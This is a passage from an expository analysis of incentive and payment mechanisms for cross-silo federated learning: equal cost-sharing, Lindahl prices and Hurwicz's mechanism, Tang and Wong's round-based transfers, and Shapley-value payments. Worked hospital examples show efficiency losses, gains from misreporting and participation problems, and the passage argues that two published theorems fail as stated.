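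Murhekar and colleagues call the restriction to positive contributions mild because the server can refuse to deal with a client that contributes nothing, but a small change to the hospital example shows that the restriction matters a great deal.

### When one client values the model more

Suppose each sample costs 1 for either client, and the model is worth 2√S to client 1 and 4√S to client 2. Because their costs are equal, β\* is 1/2 and the clients split the total cost equally. Client 1's utility is 2√S − S/2, which peaks at S = 4. Client 2's is 4√S − S/2, which peaks at S = 16.

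Client 2 therefore keeps collecting until there are 16 samples. Client 1 would prefer fewer, but it can't remove samples that client 2 has collected. It does best by supplying none, but it still has to pay half the cost of all 16.

| | Total samples | Utility of client 1 | Utility of client 2 | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 1 and 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Shared model, no payments | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
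| Payments with β = 1/2 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Highest welfare, cost split equally | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9 |

The payments quadruple the amount of data but leave social welfare unchanged, as the clients go from collecting too little to collecting too much. The average utility stays at 4 while the two clients' utilities move apart, so every p-mean with p below 1 falls, including Nash welfare, which drops from 4 to 0.

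Client 1 would also leave, because it can get a utility of 1 by training alone. Both clients would then train alone, and welfare would fall to 5. Requiring a positive contribution doesn't help, because client 1 could supply one sample, client 2 would supply the other 15, and their utilities would be the same. A fixed payment would help, and Alkarmi and colleagues suggest giving such a client an upfront sum equal to its shortfall, which here is 1. Client 2 could pay up to 4, since its utility is 8 with client 1 and 4 without. But a fixed sum doesn't change how much either client wants to contribute, so they would still collect 16 samples and welfare would still be 8.

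The damage the scheme does depends on how much the clients differ. Suppose client 2 values the model k times as much as client 1. With payments, the clients collect 4k² samples and welfare is 4k. Without payments, welfare is k² + 2k. The maximum possible welfare is (1 + k)².

| Client 2's payoff, as a multiple of client 1's | Welfare without payments | Welfare with payments | Highest possible welfare | Client 1's utility with payments |
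|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 5.25 | 6 | 6.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 16 | −6 |

Small differences are harmless, and the scheme still recovers three quarters of the welfare lost to free-riding when k is 1.5. Client 1 would do better alone once k is above about 1.7, and the payments lower total welfare once k is above 2.

This does not contradict Theorem 4.1, which covers only equilibria in which everyone contributes, because client 1 contributes nothing. But the theorem rarely applies. With equal costs, everyone contributes only if all clients want exactly the same total. If client 2 valued the model 1% more than client 1, client 2 would supply all 4.08 samples and client 1 would supply none. The loss of welfare would be negligible, but the theorem would not apply.

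Equilibria in which both clients contribute are less fragile if money matters more to a client that has less of it, and if β is a little below 1 − 1/n. Suppose two clients have budgets of 10 and 10.5, each sample costs 1, and each client's utility is the logarithm of its remaining money plus the logarithm of S. At β = 0.5, the richer client supplies all 10.5 samples. At β = 0.4, the richer client supplies about 5.9 and the poorer about 3.4, for a total about 9% below the efficient 10.25. This doesn't apply to the hospitals, because an extra unit of money is worth the same to them however much they have.

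Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1997), in *On the possibility of efficient private provision of public goods*, studied a broader family of linear taxes and subsidies, including those where a person's tax depends only on the sum of everyone else's contributions. They distinguished whether such a policy increases the supply of a public good from whether it makes the supply efficient. The payments in the table increase the supply but do not make it efficient.

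### When the clients' costs differ

Equal cost-sharing deals with unequal costs better than might be expected. At β = 1 − 1/n, each client bears 1/n of the total cost K, even if the clients' costs differ and even if they rise faster than the number of samples. If all clients have the same payoff a, each has the utility

u_i = a − K/n = (n·a − K)/n

With these taxes and subsidies, each client's utility is exactly one nth of social welfare, where n is the number of clients. A client that maximises its own utility therefore maximises everyone's. Because all utilities are equal, the outcome is also best for every p-mean, whatever payments the alternatives allow.

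Suppose a sample costs hospital B 2 instead of 1, while both hospitals still value the model at 2√S. With β = 1/2, A wants a total of four samples and B wants a total of only one. A supplies all four and B pays A 2, so each has a utility of 2 and welfare is 4, the maximum.

The theorem's rate gives lower welfare. For costs of 1 and 2, β\* is 1/3, so a sample costs A 2/3 after the subsidy. A stops at 2.25 samples, and welfare is 3.75. Murhekar and colleagues lower the rate when costs differ, which weakens a scheme that was already exactly right for these hospitals.

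The same thing happens in the introductory example, where a sample costs the two clients 5 and 4. The rate β = 1/2 gives the best outcome for every p-mean, with 0.71 samples and a utility of 5.17 each. The rate β\* = 4/9 is almost as good: the client with the lower cost supplies 0.67 samples, and the utilities are 5.32 and 5.02. But Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover this example, which was meant to motivate it, because the other client contributes nothing at either rate.

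For everyone to contribute when costs differ, the client with the higher cost must also have a higher payoff. Take two clients with unit costs of 1 and 4, and payoffs of 1.6√S and 6.4√S. They might be a small clinic with its records in good order and a large hospital that has to digitise paper files. The equation gives β\* = 1/5 = 0.2. After the subsidy, a sample costs 0.8 for client 1 and 3.2 for client 2. Their marginal payoffs are 0.8/√S and 3.2/√S, so both want the total to be one sample.

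Any division of that sample between them is a Nash equilibrium. The divisions are not equally good, however.

| Samples from clients 1 and 2 | Utility of client 1 | Utility of client 2 | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

If client 1 supplies s₁, its utility is 0.8 and client 2's is 3.2 + 3s₁. Client 1 doesn't mind which of them collects the sample, because its own sample costs it 0.8 after the subsidy and one from client 2 costs it 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in tax. Client 2 strongly prefers that client 1 collect it, because its own sample costs it 3.2 after the subsidy and one from client 1 costs it only 0.2 in tax.

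All three rows meet the conditions of Theorem 4.1, since both clients contribute, costs are linear, and β is β\*. According to the theorem, each row should therefore maximise every p-mean among plans in which both clients contribute. But the second row Pareto-dominates the first, because client 2 is better off and client 1 is no worse off. Every p-mean with a finite p is higher in the second row than in the first, and higher still in the third. As long as both clients contribute, shifting slightly more of the work from client 2 to client 1 would raise these p-means further. So none of these equilibria maximises any of them, and the theorem as stated is false.

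The theorem still fails when the budgets in its model are included. They add a constant to each client's utility, the same in every row, so the dominated outcomes stay dominated. In this example, the theorem's claim holds only for the welfare of the worst-off client, because client 1 is the worse off in every row and gets the most it can under the payment formula.

All of these equilibria are also far from the optimum, in which client 1 collects 16 samples at a cost of 16 and welfare is 16. They are a modest improvement on free-riding without payments, which gives a welfare of between 3.84 and 5.76, depending on who collects the samples. Both clients are better off than they would be alone, where their utilities are 0.64 and 2.56.

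The failure at p = 1 is general. Suppose clients with different unit costs all contribute, and their utilities are measured in money. Moving a little data collection from a client with a higher unit cost to one with a lower unit cost reduces the total cost without changing S or anyone's payoff. Since payments cancel out, social welfare rises. No equilibrium of this kind can therefore maximise social welfare, whatever the value of β.

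### The gap in the proof

A plan maximises a concave score under constraints if we can find a multiplier for each client that satisfies a set of equations called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. A client's multiplier is how much the score would rise if that client had one more unit of money.

The sample equations require that one more sample from any client would raise the score by as much as the sample's cost would lower it, where each client's share of the cost is weighted by that client's multiplier. The money equations require each client's multiplier to equal the rise in the score when that client gets one more unit of money.

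The example with unit costs of 1 and 4 is small enough to check by hand. Take p = 1, so that the score is the sum of the utilities. One more sample raises the two payoffs by 0.8 + 3.2 = 4. If client 1 collects it, the cost to client 1 is 0.8 and the cost to client 2 is 0.2. If client 2 collects it, the costs are 0.8 and 3.2. With multipliers μ₁ and μ₂, the sample equations are

0.8μ₁ + 0.2μ₂ = 4

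0.8μ₁ + 3.2μ₂ = 4

The only solution is μ₁ = 5 and μ₂ = 0. But the money equations require both multipliers to be 1, because a unit of money raises the sum of utilities by 1 whoever has it. No multipliers satisfy both kinds of equation, so the equilibrium doesn't maximise that sum.

Murhekar and colleagues solve the sample equations for the multipliers, as above. They then merge the sample and money equations into a combined condition, equation 26 in their appendix, and choose β\* so that it holds. They never check the money equations client by client. In the example, the combined condition requires the clients' marginal payoffs, each weighted by its multiplier, to add up to 4, which they do, since 5 × 0.8 + 0 × 3.2 = 4.

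If the sample equations and the money equations all hold, the combined condition must hold too. But the combined condition can also hold when some of those equations fail, just as two numbers that should each be 1 can still add up to 2 if they are 2 and 0.

The values 5 and 0 also explain why the proof misses the better equilibria. They give no weight to client 2's money, so a change that saves client 2 money doesn't count as an improvement. When two clients have different costs, β\* always gives the one with the higher cost a multiplier of zero. But every p-mean with a finite p gives some weight to each client, so no choice of p fixes the argument.

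The formula for the multipliers also fails when costs are equal, this time because it becomes zero divided by zero. The result still holds in that case by a simpler argument, since each client's utility depends only on the total and peaks at the same point. The proof therefore fails for unequal costs, the case where the theorem was meant to go beyond Falkinger.

The experiments were not set up to expose the error, because Murhekar and colleagues gave every client the same cost of 0.005 per sample, which made β\* equal to 1 − 1/n.

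There appears to be no published correction or reply. In their abstract on the conference's website, Murhekar and colleagues still claim that the scheme maximises "any p-mean welfare function" in equilibrium. Doshi and colleagues, in a March 2026 version of their paper, credit the scheme with reaching maximum welfare under constraints. Three of the original team have since moved to a different way of setting payments, based on each client's share of the value that the group creates. The abstract of that later work, *You Get What You Give* (Murhekar, Song and colleagues, 2025), doesn't mention the earlier theorem.

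### What the server has to know

A consortium whose members value the model about equally could still use the scheme, with β = 1 − 1/n in place of β\*. This rule is easy to explain, since it amounts to sharing the cost equally. The scheme doesn't conflict with Green and Laffont's impossibility theorem, because it assumes that members' payoffs are alike.

It must also know the costs. Murhekar and colleagues argue that it often does, for example when clients label images from a public collection at a known price. They leave private costs as an open question.

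A client that can inflate its costs has a strong reason to do so. Suppose hospital A tells the server that a sample costs it 2, when both hospitals' real cost is 1. The server computes β\* = 1/3 and refunds A 1/3 × 2 = 0.67 per sample, so each sample costs A only 0.33. A collects nine samples at a real cost of 9 and receives 6 from B. A's utility rises from 2 to 3, B's falls from 2 to 0, and welfare falls from 4 to 3. With β fixed at 1/2, A would gain even more from lying, because the refund would cover its whole cost. A would then collect as many samples as it could, and B would pay for all of them.

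Hospitals may have receipts for labelling, but much of the cost of contributing to federated learning is harder to audit, such as staff time and the privacy that patients give up. The scheme also subsidises expensive collection more than cheap collection. In the example with unit costs of 1 and 4, client 2 gets back 0.8 per sample and client 1 gets 0.2, although their samples are equally useful.

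When clients' payoffs differ, no single rate works for everyone. For the clients with payoffs of 2√S and 4√S, welfare is highest, at 9, when the total is nine samples. Client 1 wants that total if it bears a third of the cost, and client 2 wants it if it bears two thirds. Their utilities are then 3 and 6, each more than that client could get alone.

To set those shares, the server has to know that client 2 values the model twice as much as client 1 does. If the server asks, it again faces the problem of dishonest reports, because client 2 could raise its utility from 6 to 8 by claiming the same payoff as client 1 and getting an equal split.

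## How do mechanisms based on proposed quantities and prices work?

Hospital A is the client with a payoff of 2√S, and hospital B is the client with a payoff of 4√S. A sample still costs either of them 1 to collect. If A bears a third of the cost and B two thirds, both want the efficient nine samples. A then pays a personal price of 1/3 for every sample in the pool, whoever collects it, and B pays 2/3. At nine samples, one more is worth 1/√9 = 1/3 to A and 2/√9 = 2/3 to B, which equals the price each pays. A pays 3 in total and B pays 6, leaving them with utilities of 3 and 6.

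Economists call these Lindahl prices, after Erik Lindahl, who proposed in 1919 that people should pay for public goods this way. Everyone gets the same amount of a public good, so prices have to differ between people, whereas in an ordinary market everyone faces the same price and buys a different amount. Lindahl prices add up to the cost of one more unit, and at those prices everyone wants the same quantity. Each client's price then equals its marginal payoff, so the outcome meets Samuelson's condition.

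Lindahl prices maximise social welfare, but they do not maximise p-mean welfare for p below 1, which would be highest if each hospital had a utility of 4.5.

If the server asks the hospitals for their payoffs to set these prices, it again invites dishonest answers. A does best by claiming that the model is worthless to it. The server then chooses the four samples that B's payoff alone justifies, and B pays for all of them. A's utility rises from 3 to 4, while B's falls from 6 to 4. B can do no better than tell the truth, so the outcome is the same as without payments. Thomson (1979) analysed games of this kind in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*.

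### Hurwicz's construction

It is easy to design a mechanism in which the efficient outcome is one of several equilibria, but hard to rule out the inefficient ones. Healy (2008), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, describes a crude mechanism in which each participant reports everyone's payoffs. The designer acts on the reports if they all agree and punishes everyone severely if they don't. Everyone telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but everyone giving the same false report is also an equilibrium.

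Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published the first public-goods mechanism with efficient Nash equilibria in 1977, but it could leave some people worse off than with no public good. Leonid Hurwicz solved that problem in *Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points* (1979) with a mechanism whose equilibria are the Lindahl outcomes.

Imagine the n participants in a circle. Participant i sends a proposed quantity s_i and a price message z_i, which can't be negative. The group supplies y, the average of the proposed quantities. If a unit costs c, participant i pays

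t_i = y · (c/n + z_{i+1} − z_{i+2}) + z_i · (s_i − s_{i+1})² − z_{i+1} · (s_{i+1} − s_{i+2})²

The first bracket is participant i's personal price, which is an equal share of the cost plus the difference between the price messages of the next two people in the circle. Participant i's own message isn't in it, so nobody can lower their own price by changing their message. The differences cancel around the circle, so the prices always add up to c. The second term is a fine for proposing a different quantity from one's neighbour, and the third gives participant i the fine that this neighbour pays.

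The rule needs at least three participants because, with only two, the second person along the circle from participant i is participant i again. *Balanced outcome functions yielding Walrasian and Lindahl allocations at Nash equilibrium points* (Hurwicz, 1979) also covers groups of two. A simpler fix, which Tang and Wong use for their own mechanism, is to add a dummy participant with no payoff and no costs, as C is here.

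| | Proposed samples | Price message | Price per sample | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 − 0 = 2/3 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 1/3 | 1/3 + 0 − 1/3 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

A could lower the total to eight by proposing six, but at a price of 1/3 it wants a total of nine. B also wants nine at its price. These messages are therefore a Nash equilibrium, although neither hospital has told the server how much it values the model.

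Every other equilibrium is efficient too. Any participant can move the average to any value by changing its own proposal, so in equilibrium each must already have the quantity it prefers at its own price, and those prices add up to the cost. The fines don't change this, because a participant whose proposal differs from its neighbour's can avoid the fine by setting its own price message to zero.

Hurwicz's result is consistent with the impossibility theorems for truthful mechanisms because a Nash equilibrium only requires each participant's message to be a best response to the messages the others actually send.

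When it matters who contributes, a single proposed quantity is not enough. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) describes a version for firms whose spending on computer security also protects their business partners. Each firm proposes a level of spending and a price for every firm, so ten firms would send 20 numbers each. *Local public good provisioning in networks* (2012) shortens the messages for networks in which each member's actions affect only some of the others.

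Alkarmi and colleagues apply that network version to federated learning. In equilibrium, a client gets back the cost of its own samples and pays its marginal payoff for every sample in the pool. If A and B were part of a larger group with the same prices, they would again pay 3 and 6 for nine samples. The scheme requires every client's data to be useful to at least two other clients. For smaller groups, Alkarmi and colleagues suggest direct negotiation.

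### Training rounds as the shared good

Tang and Wong adapt this approach to a consortium whose members' datasets are fixed. Each organisation decides how much computing power to use. Training has a deadline, and a round ends only when the slowest organisation has sent in its update, so computing faster than the slowest member is wasteful. The number of rounds, r, therefore determines how much computing power each organisation should use. If the deadline is 60 seconds and the members want 100 rounds, each has 0.6 seconds per round to compute its update and to send and receive the model.

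An organisation's payoff is the drop in the model's loss times the revenue it earns per unit of loss. Its costs are for communication, renting servers and electricity. Finding the best computing speeds for all the organisations together is a non-convex problem, which can be hard to solve. The problem becomes simple when written in terms of r, because total welfare rises to a single peak and then falls as r increases.

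Organisation n sends the server two numbers: γ_n, the number of rounds it wants, and π_n, a price message that can be positive or negative. The server sets the number of rounds and the transfer m_n to each organisation by these rules:

r = average of all γ_n

m_n = r · (π_{n+1} − π_{n+2})

The transfer uses the same price difference as Hurwicz's mechanism. It does not include an equal share of the cost, because each organisation pays for its own computing, and it has no fines for disagreeing.

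Suppose C is now a real hospital, r rounds are worth 2√r to A, 4√r to B and 6√r to C, and each round costs each of them 1. Without transfers, A wants one round, B wants four and C wants nine. A has no reason to compute faster than one round requires, so B and C are limited to one round too. The price messages 0, 1/2 and 0 make all three want four rounds.

| | Transfer per round | Utility with one round and no transfers | Utility with four rounds and transfers |
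|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −1/2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 0 | 9 | 12 |

In this model, no organisation can do another's share of a round, so free-riding comes only from differences between the organisations. If all three were alike, they would all want the same number of rounds, which would also be best for the group. By contrast, hospitals that pool samples free-ride even when identical, because one hospital's samples can replace another's.

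### The proofs, and an equilibrium they miss

Tang and Wong prove three properties, including budget balance, which holds because every price message enters one organisation's transfer with a plus sign and another's with a minus sign.

Efficiency follows from what each organisation wants in equilibrium. Given its transfer per round, organisation n is content with r if

U_n′(r) − C_n′(r) + π_{n+1} − π_{n+2} = 0

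where U_n′ is its marginal payoff from one more round and C_n′ its marginal cost. When these equations are added up over all organisations, the price messages cancel. The marginal payoffs then add up to the marginal costs, which is Samuelson's condition for rounds.

With no rounds, an organisation would have no payoff, cost or transfer, so its utility would be zero. Its utility at its favourite number of rounds can't be lower, so individual rationality holds.

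The proofs assume that an organisation can move the average to any number of rounds, but Tang and Wong only allow proposals between zero and a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 30 and the three hospitals send the price messages 0, 1 and −1. A receives 2 per round, while B and C each pay 1. A proposes 30 rounds and the others propose zero, which gives an average of ten. A can't ask for more, B and C can't ask for fewer, and nobody can change their own transfer per round. This is a Nash equilibrium, but welfare is 7.9 instead of 12, and B has a utility of −7.4.

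So the theorem that every equilibrium is efficient is false as stated, though it holds when all proposals lie strictly between zero and the maximum. Letting organisations propose any number, as in the mechanism that Naghizadeh and Liu describe, would also rule out this equilibrium.

### Reaching the equilibrium step by step

The hospitals need the right price messages to reach four rounds, but none of them knows the others' payoffs. A hospital also has no reason to prefer one price message to another, because its price message doesn't affect its own transfer. Tang and Wong therefore give the organisations an algorithm to follow.

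The organisations start from random messages, which the server shares with everyone. Each organisation then works out the number of rounds that would maximise its utility at its current transfer per round, with a penalty for differences between neighbours' proposals. It moves its proposal part of the way towards that number.

Each organisation also adjusts its price message by comparing the proposals of the two organisations before it in the circle. It raises its message if the one further back wants more rounds than the nearer one. This lowers the transfer to the organisation that wants more rounds and raises the transfer to the one that wants fewer, so their next proposals should be closer together. The process stops when the proposals hardly change.

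The algorithm comes from optimisation theory. Tang and Wong give each organisation its own copy of r and require all the copies to be equal. The price messages act as multipliers on that requirement, measuring how much welfare would change if the requirement were relaxed slightly. By a known theorem, the algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium if the penalty makes each organisation's problem strictly concave. Everyone proposes the same number in that equilibrium, so the algorithm does not end at the lopsided one.

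Tang and Wong simulated ten organisations that each held 600 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The curve they fitted to the model's loss falls from 2.3 before training to about 0.02 after 100 rounds. When all organisations valued accuracy equally, the transfers converged to zero. When half of them valued it four times as much as the rest, that half paid the others. Welfare matched the optimum throughout. Tang and Wong's algorithm needed about a third fewer steps than a standard method with ten organisations and 88% fewer with 20.

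The simulated organisations followed the algorithm and their payoffs came from the fitted curve, so the match with the optimum only confirms the mathematics.

### Replacing the server with a blockchain

A consortium of competitors may not trust anyone to run the server. Tang, Peng and Wong (2024), in *A Blockchain-Empowered Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, replace the server with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract collects the messages, checks whether they have converged and works out who pays whom. Each blockchain payment incurs a fee, so they also design a method that needs at most twice the minimum number of payments.

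In a test version built on Ethereum, a public blockchain, ten organisations took 1.11 hours to agree, which is short compared with the expected training time of one to ten days. In separate simulations, welfare matched the optimum again, while organisations without the mechanism trained for fewer rounds and reached lower welfare. The gap grew as their valuations moved further apart.

The 2024 paper adds a property called fulfilment of agreement, which means that once the transfer per round is fixed, no organisation gains by using more or less computing power than agreed. In the three-hospital example, C could slow down so that only three rounds are finished. It would save computing costs and pay less to A, but its utility would fall from 6 to 5.9. Speeding up would gain it nothing, because the others would still take as long to finish each round.

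The payments depend on how many rounds an organisation finishes, not on the work it puts into them. An organisation can skip its training, send back a slightly altered copy of the model and still finish every round on time, so it saves the cost of computing and gets its transfer. Fulfilment of agreement doesn't cover this kind of cheating.

### Does it pay to follow the update rule?

Fulfilment of agreement also doesn't cover the negotiation that sets the transfers. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing its message if the others keep theirs fixed, but while the algorithm is running, the others change their messages in response.

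Suppose hospital A runs the algorithm as if the model were worthless to it. The messages then converge to the equilibrium that would be correct if the model really were worthless to A. In this equilibrium there are 2.78 rounds, and A receives a transfer of 1 per round, which covers all its costs.

| | Utility if A is honest | Utility if A pretends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.33 |
| B | 4 | 3.33 |
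| C | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 11.67 |

The other hospitals can't catch A, because a hospital that really had no use for the model would send the same messages. A only has to know that asking for fewer rounds than the others raises its transfer, and doesn't need to know anything about their payoffs.

The algorithm keeps the organisations' payoffs private, but they still have a reason to misstate them. The efficient outcome depends on the organisations running the software as supplied and entering their true payoffs. An auditor might be able to check the software, but can't check whether the payoffs are true.

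This problem gets worse in larger groups. Suppose n identical hospitals each value r rounds at 2√r, and a round costs each of them 1. If all are honest, each has a utility of 1. A hospital that pretends the model is worthless to it gets 1.33 if there are three hospitals and 1.8 if there are ten. A small member hardly affects the number of rounds, so it can avoid paying and still get nearly as good a model. In a market for private goods, by contrast, a small trader gains little by misleading others about what it wants, because it hardly affects the price.

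Experiments with people give further reason for caution. Van Essen and Walker (2015), in *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods*, call the results for mechanisms of this family "mixed at best". Some groups took a long time to reach equilibrium or never did. Before equilibrium was reached, some participants ended up worse off than if they had not taken part, and some outcomes weren't feasible.

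Van Essen and Walker propose a mechanism that is safer outside equilibrium. In the version for two people, a buyer and a seller each name a price and the largest quantity they would trade at it. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade the smaller quantity at the average of the two prices. Otherwise they don't trade. Someone who only makes offers they would be happy to see accepted can't lose, whatever the other person does.

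Van Essen and Walker extend this to public goods and larger groups. The drawback of this safety is that it allows many inefficient equilibria, including one in which nothing happens. The Lindahl outcome is the only equilibrium in which no group of participants could do better by changing their offers together.

### Staying out

A hospital can also refuse to take part. In the example with samples, A has a utility of 3 at Lindahl prices. If A stays out but still gets the finished model, perhaps because the consortium publishes it, B collects four samples for itself and A has a utility of 4 without paying anything. So A stays out, and welfare falls from 9 to 8. B does better by taking part, which gives it a utility of 6. If B left, A would want only one sample, so B would have to collect most of the data itself and would have a utility of at most 5.

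| | Hospital A's utility |
|---|---|
| Takes part at Lindahl prices | 3 |
| Stays out and still gets the model | 4 |
| Stays out and trains alone | 1 |

A would stay in if it paid 2 instead of 3, which would give it a utility of 4 and B a utility of 5. But with three identical hospitals, each with the original payoff of 2√S, no payments can keep everyone in. Together they would collect nine samples and have a total welfare of 9, an average of 3 each. If one stayed out, the other two would collect four samples, and the outsider would have a utility of 4. Each hospital would therefore need a utility of at least 4 to stay, or 12 in total, which is more than the 9 available.

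Naghizadeh and Liu prove that when outsiders also benefit, no payment scheme can guarantee all three of an efficient outcome, voluntary participation and a budget without a deficit. In one of their counterexamples, a central firm's security protects every other firm, while each of the others protects only itself and the central firm. It is efficient for the central firm to do all the spending.

Suppose there are ten firms and each firm's expected loss falls exponentially with the security that protects it. By the formulas, the centre would take part only if it were paid at least 1.4 times the cost of a unit of security. The other nine firms would pay a total of at most a tenth of the cost of a unit, because each knows that the centre would spend almost as much on security without its money.

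Their result doesn't mean that such schemes always fail. In some of their examples, firms took part willingly because a firm that left would have to invest heavily in its own security while the others relied on it.

Under Lindahl prices, people can gain by not taking part, even in quite ordinary cases. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, give an example with two people who value y units of a public good at 2 ln y and 3 ln y, where a unit costs 1. At Lindahl prices they buy five units together. If the person who values the good less stays out, the other buys three units alone, and the outsider's utility rises from 4.2 to 5.2. The person who values it more would also gain by staying out, but only from 5.8 to 6.1. Saijo and Yamato show that the range of cases in which everyone wants to take part shrinks as the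 group grows, and eventually disappears.

These results don't contradict the individual rationality that Hurwicz's mechanism guarantees, because the two rest on different assumptions about what happens when someone refuses to take part. Individual rationality in this literature usually assumes that nobody then supplies the good, whereas Saijo and Yamato assume that the others carry on.

Tang and Wong use the weaker comparison, requiring only that utility not be negative. But they also describe the model as non-excludable, and if outsiders can get the model, the stronger comparison is the relevant one. Their payoff depends on the number of rounds and not on whose data go into the model, so it can't be used to calculate what an organisation would lose by leaving and training on its own data.

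If outsiders get nothing, the problem disappears for the hospitals, because A gets only 1 by training alone. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that in their version of Hurwicz's mechanism, every client does at least as well as it would alone, provided that nobody's data harm anyone else. For the hospitals, this is because each gets the total it likes best at Lindahl prices and pays only part of the cost of each sample. Alone, it would also choose its own total, but would pay the full cost.

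A consortium can usually write such a rule into its contract, but its members also have to keep to it. Once B has trained a model on four samples, a copy costs nothing to make and is worth 4 to A, so B would gain by selling A a copy at any price. If A expects to pay less than 1, it does better to wait for the copy than to join.

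## What is lost when payments reward fairness or the amount of data instead?

At Lindahl prices, a hospital's bill depends on what the model is worth to it. Even if A collects all four samples and B none, both end up with a utility of 2. A might reasonably object that it did all the work, and a government that wants better diagnoses for everyone might object that four samples are too few. Researchers have designed payment rules to address each complaint, but each rule gives up some social welfare.

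### What each client's data added

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a joint gain according to how much each participant added to it. If clients hand over their data one at a time, each gets credit for the rise in everyone's total payoff when its data arrive. This credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

Suppose A supplies three samples and B one. The two hospitals' payoffs add up to 4√S.

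| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 6.93 | 1.07 |
| B first | 4 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.46 | 2.54 |

The credits always add up to the total payoff, which is 8 here. B supplied a quarter of the samples but gets almost a third of the credit, because returns diminish and B's single sample is sometimes the first to arrive.

In *You Get What You Give*, Murhekar and colleagues turn this into a payment rule called M^Shap. With φ_i for client i's Shapley value and a_i for its payoff, the payment is

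p_i = φ_i − a_i

In the example, each hospital has a payoff of 4, so B pays A 1.46. Each client's utility is then its Shapley value minus its cost, giving A a utility of 2.46 and B 1.54. The budget balances because the Shapley values and the payoffs add up to the same total. Murhekar and colleagues call the result reciprocal fairness. They show that Nash equilibria exist under mild conditions, and give guarantees on accuracy, welfare and total data at those equilibria.

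Rewarding participants in proportion to their contribution is a notion of fairness that no p-mean captures, and it can be harsh. If B has no patients to spare, its Shapley value is zero and it pays its whole payoff of 4 to A. A then has a utility of 4 and B has 0, so the Nash welfare is zero.

### Why clients collect too much

At the efficient outcome, each hospital collects two samples, and one more sample would add 1 to the total payoff and cost 1. Under M^Shap, A's credit for that extra sample is the average of what it adds when A's data arrive after B's, which is 1, and what it adds when they arrive first, which is 2/√2 = 1.41. The average is 1.21, more than the cost, so A keeps collecting.

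B does the same, and they stop at 2.91 samples each. Welfare is 3.83, compared with 3 without payments and a maximum of 4.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that this happens generally. They assume that costs are linear, that payoffs level off as data accumulate, and that every client's data help at least some others and harm nobody. A client's credit for an extra sample is the average of that sample's value over every group of clients that might have arrived before that client. The sample is worth at least as much to a small group as to the full federation, and strictly more when the client arrives first, so the average exceeds what the sample adds to the full federation. In an interior equilibrium, each client collects until this credit equals the cost of another sample, which is past the efficient point. So no interior equilibrium of M^Shap maximises social welfare.

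With identical clients, the total contribution is always too high. When clients differ, the theorem guarantees only that at least one of them contributes more than it would in any welfare-maximising plan, and others may contribute less. The theorem doesn't cover equilibria in which clients run out of data. For example, if each hospital has only two samples to give, each gives both, and the outcome is efficient.

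The loss is often small. Alkarmi and colleagues calculated equilibria for three identical clients at seven cost levels and three rates of diminishing returns. M^Shap led to more data and lower welfare in every case, and the gap was widest where payoffs rose fastest with data. In one of those settings, their formulas give 84 samples and welfare of 2.25 under M^Shap, compared with 44 samples and welfare of 2.33 at the optimum.

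Small differences between clients do much less damage here than under the taxes and subsidies that split costs equally.

| Two hospitals | No payments | Costs split equally | M^Shap | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 3 | 4 | 3.83 | 4 |
| B's samples cost 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.56 | 4 |
| B values the model twice as much | 8 | 8 | 8.61 | 9 |
| B values the model three times as much | 15 | 12 | 15.31 | 16 |

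M^Shap never reaches the maximum in these cases, but it stays fairly close even where equal cost-sharing does worse than no payments. It is a more robust rule for two hospitals whose valuations differ.

Larger groups lose more welfare because their clients collect too much data. However many clients there are, each one arrives first in some of the orders, and then gets credit for what its data alone would be worth to everybody. For n identical clients, this happens in 1/n of the orders and the credit is n times one client's payoff, so the two factors cancel. Each client therefore keeps the full incentive it would have had alone, plus whatever it earns in the other orders. Ten hospitals collect 252 samples instead of the efficient 100 and reach 65% of the maximum welfare. A hundred hospitals reach 26%, though this is still about 13 times what they would have without payments.

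The hospitals' payoff exaggerates the problem because it has no upper limit. With payoffs that level off, as in the three-client example, the loss approaches about a fifth of the maximum as the federation grows, because each client still collects about 40 samples when almost none are needed.

### What the server has to know

To compute the M^Shap payments, the server needs each client's payoff from the data of every possible group, and ten clients make 1,024 groups. It doesn't need to know clients' costs per sample, which the tax-and-subsidy scheme requires instead of the payoffs.

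Payoffs are the harder of the two to check. If hospital B tells the server that the model is worthless to it, the server no longer counts B's payoff in the total to be divided. B keeps that payoff and also gets a share of A's. Once both hospitals adjust their contributions, B's utility is 3.66, up from 1.91, and A's is 0.33. (Welfare happens to end up close to 4, so the lie mostly moves money.)

A client can also gain by pretending to be two clients. Suppose A registers half of its 2.91 samples under a second name that has no payoff of its own. Some of A's data now arrive early in more of the orders, so A's combined utility rises from 1.91 to 2.35 and B's falls to 1.48. Hospitals could prevent this by checking who the members are, but that would be harder for a server that works with millions of phones.

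### Paying for benefits instead

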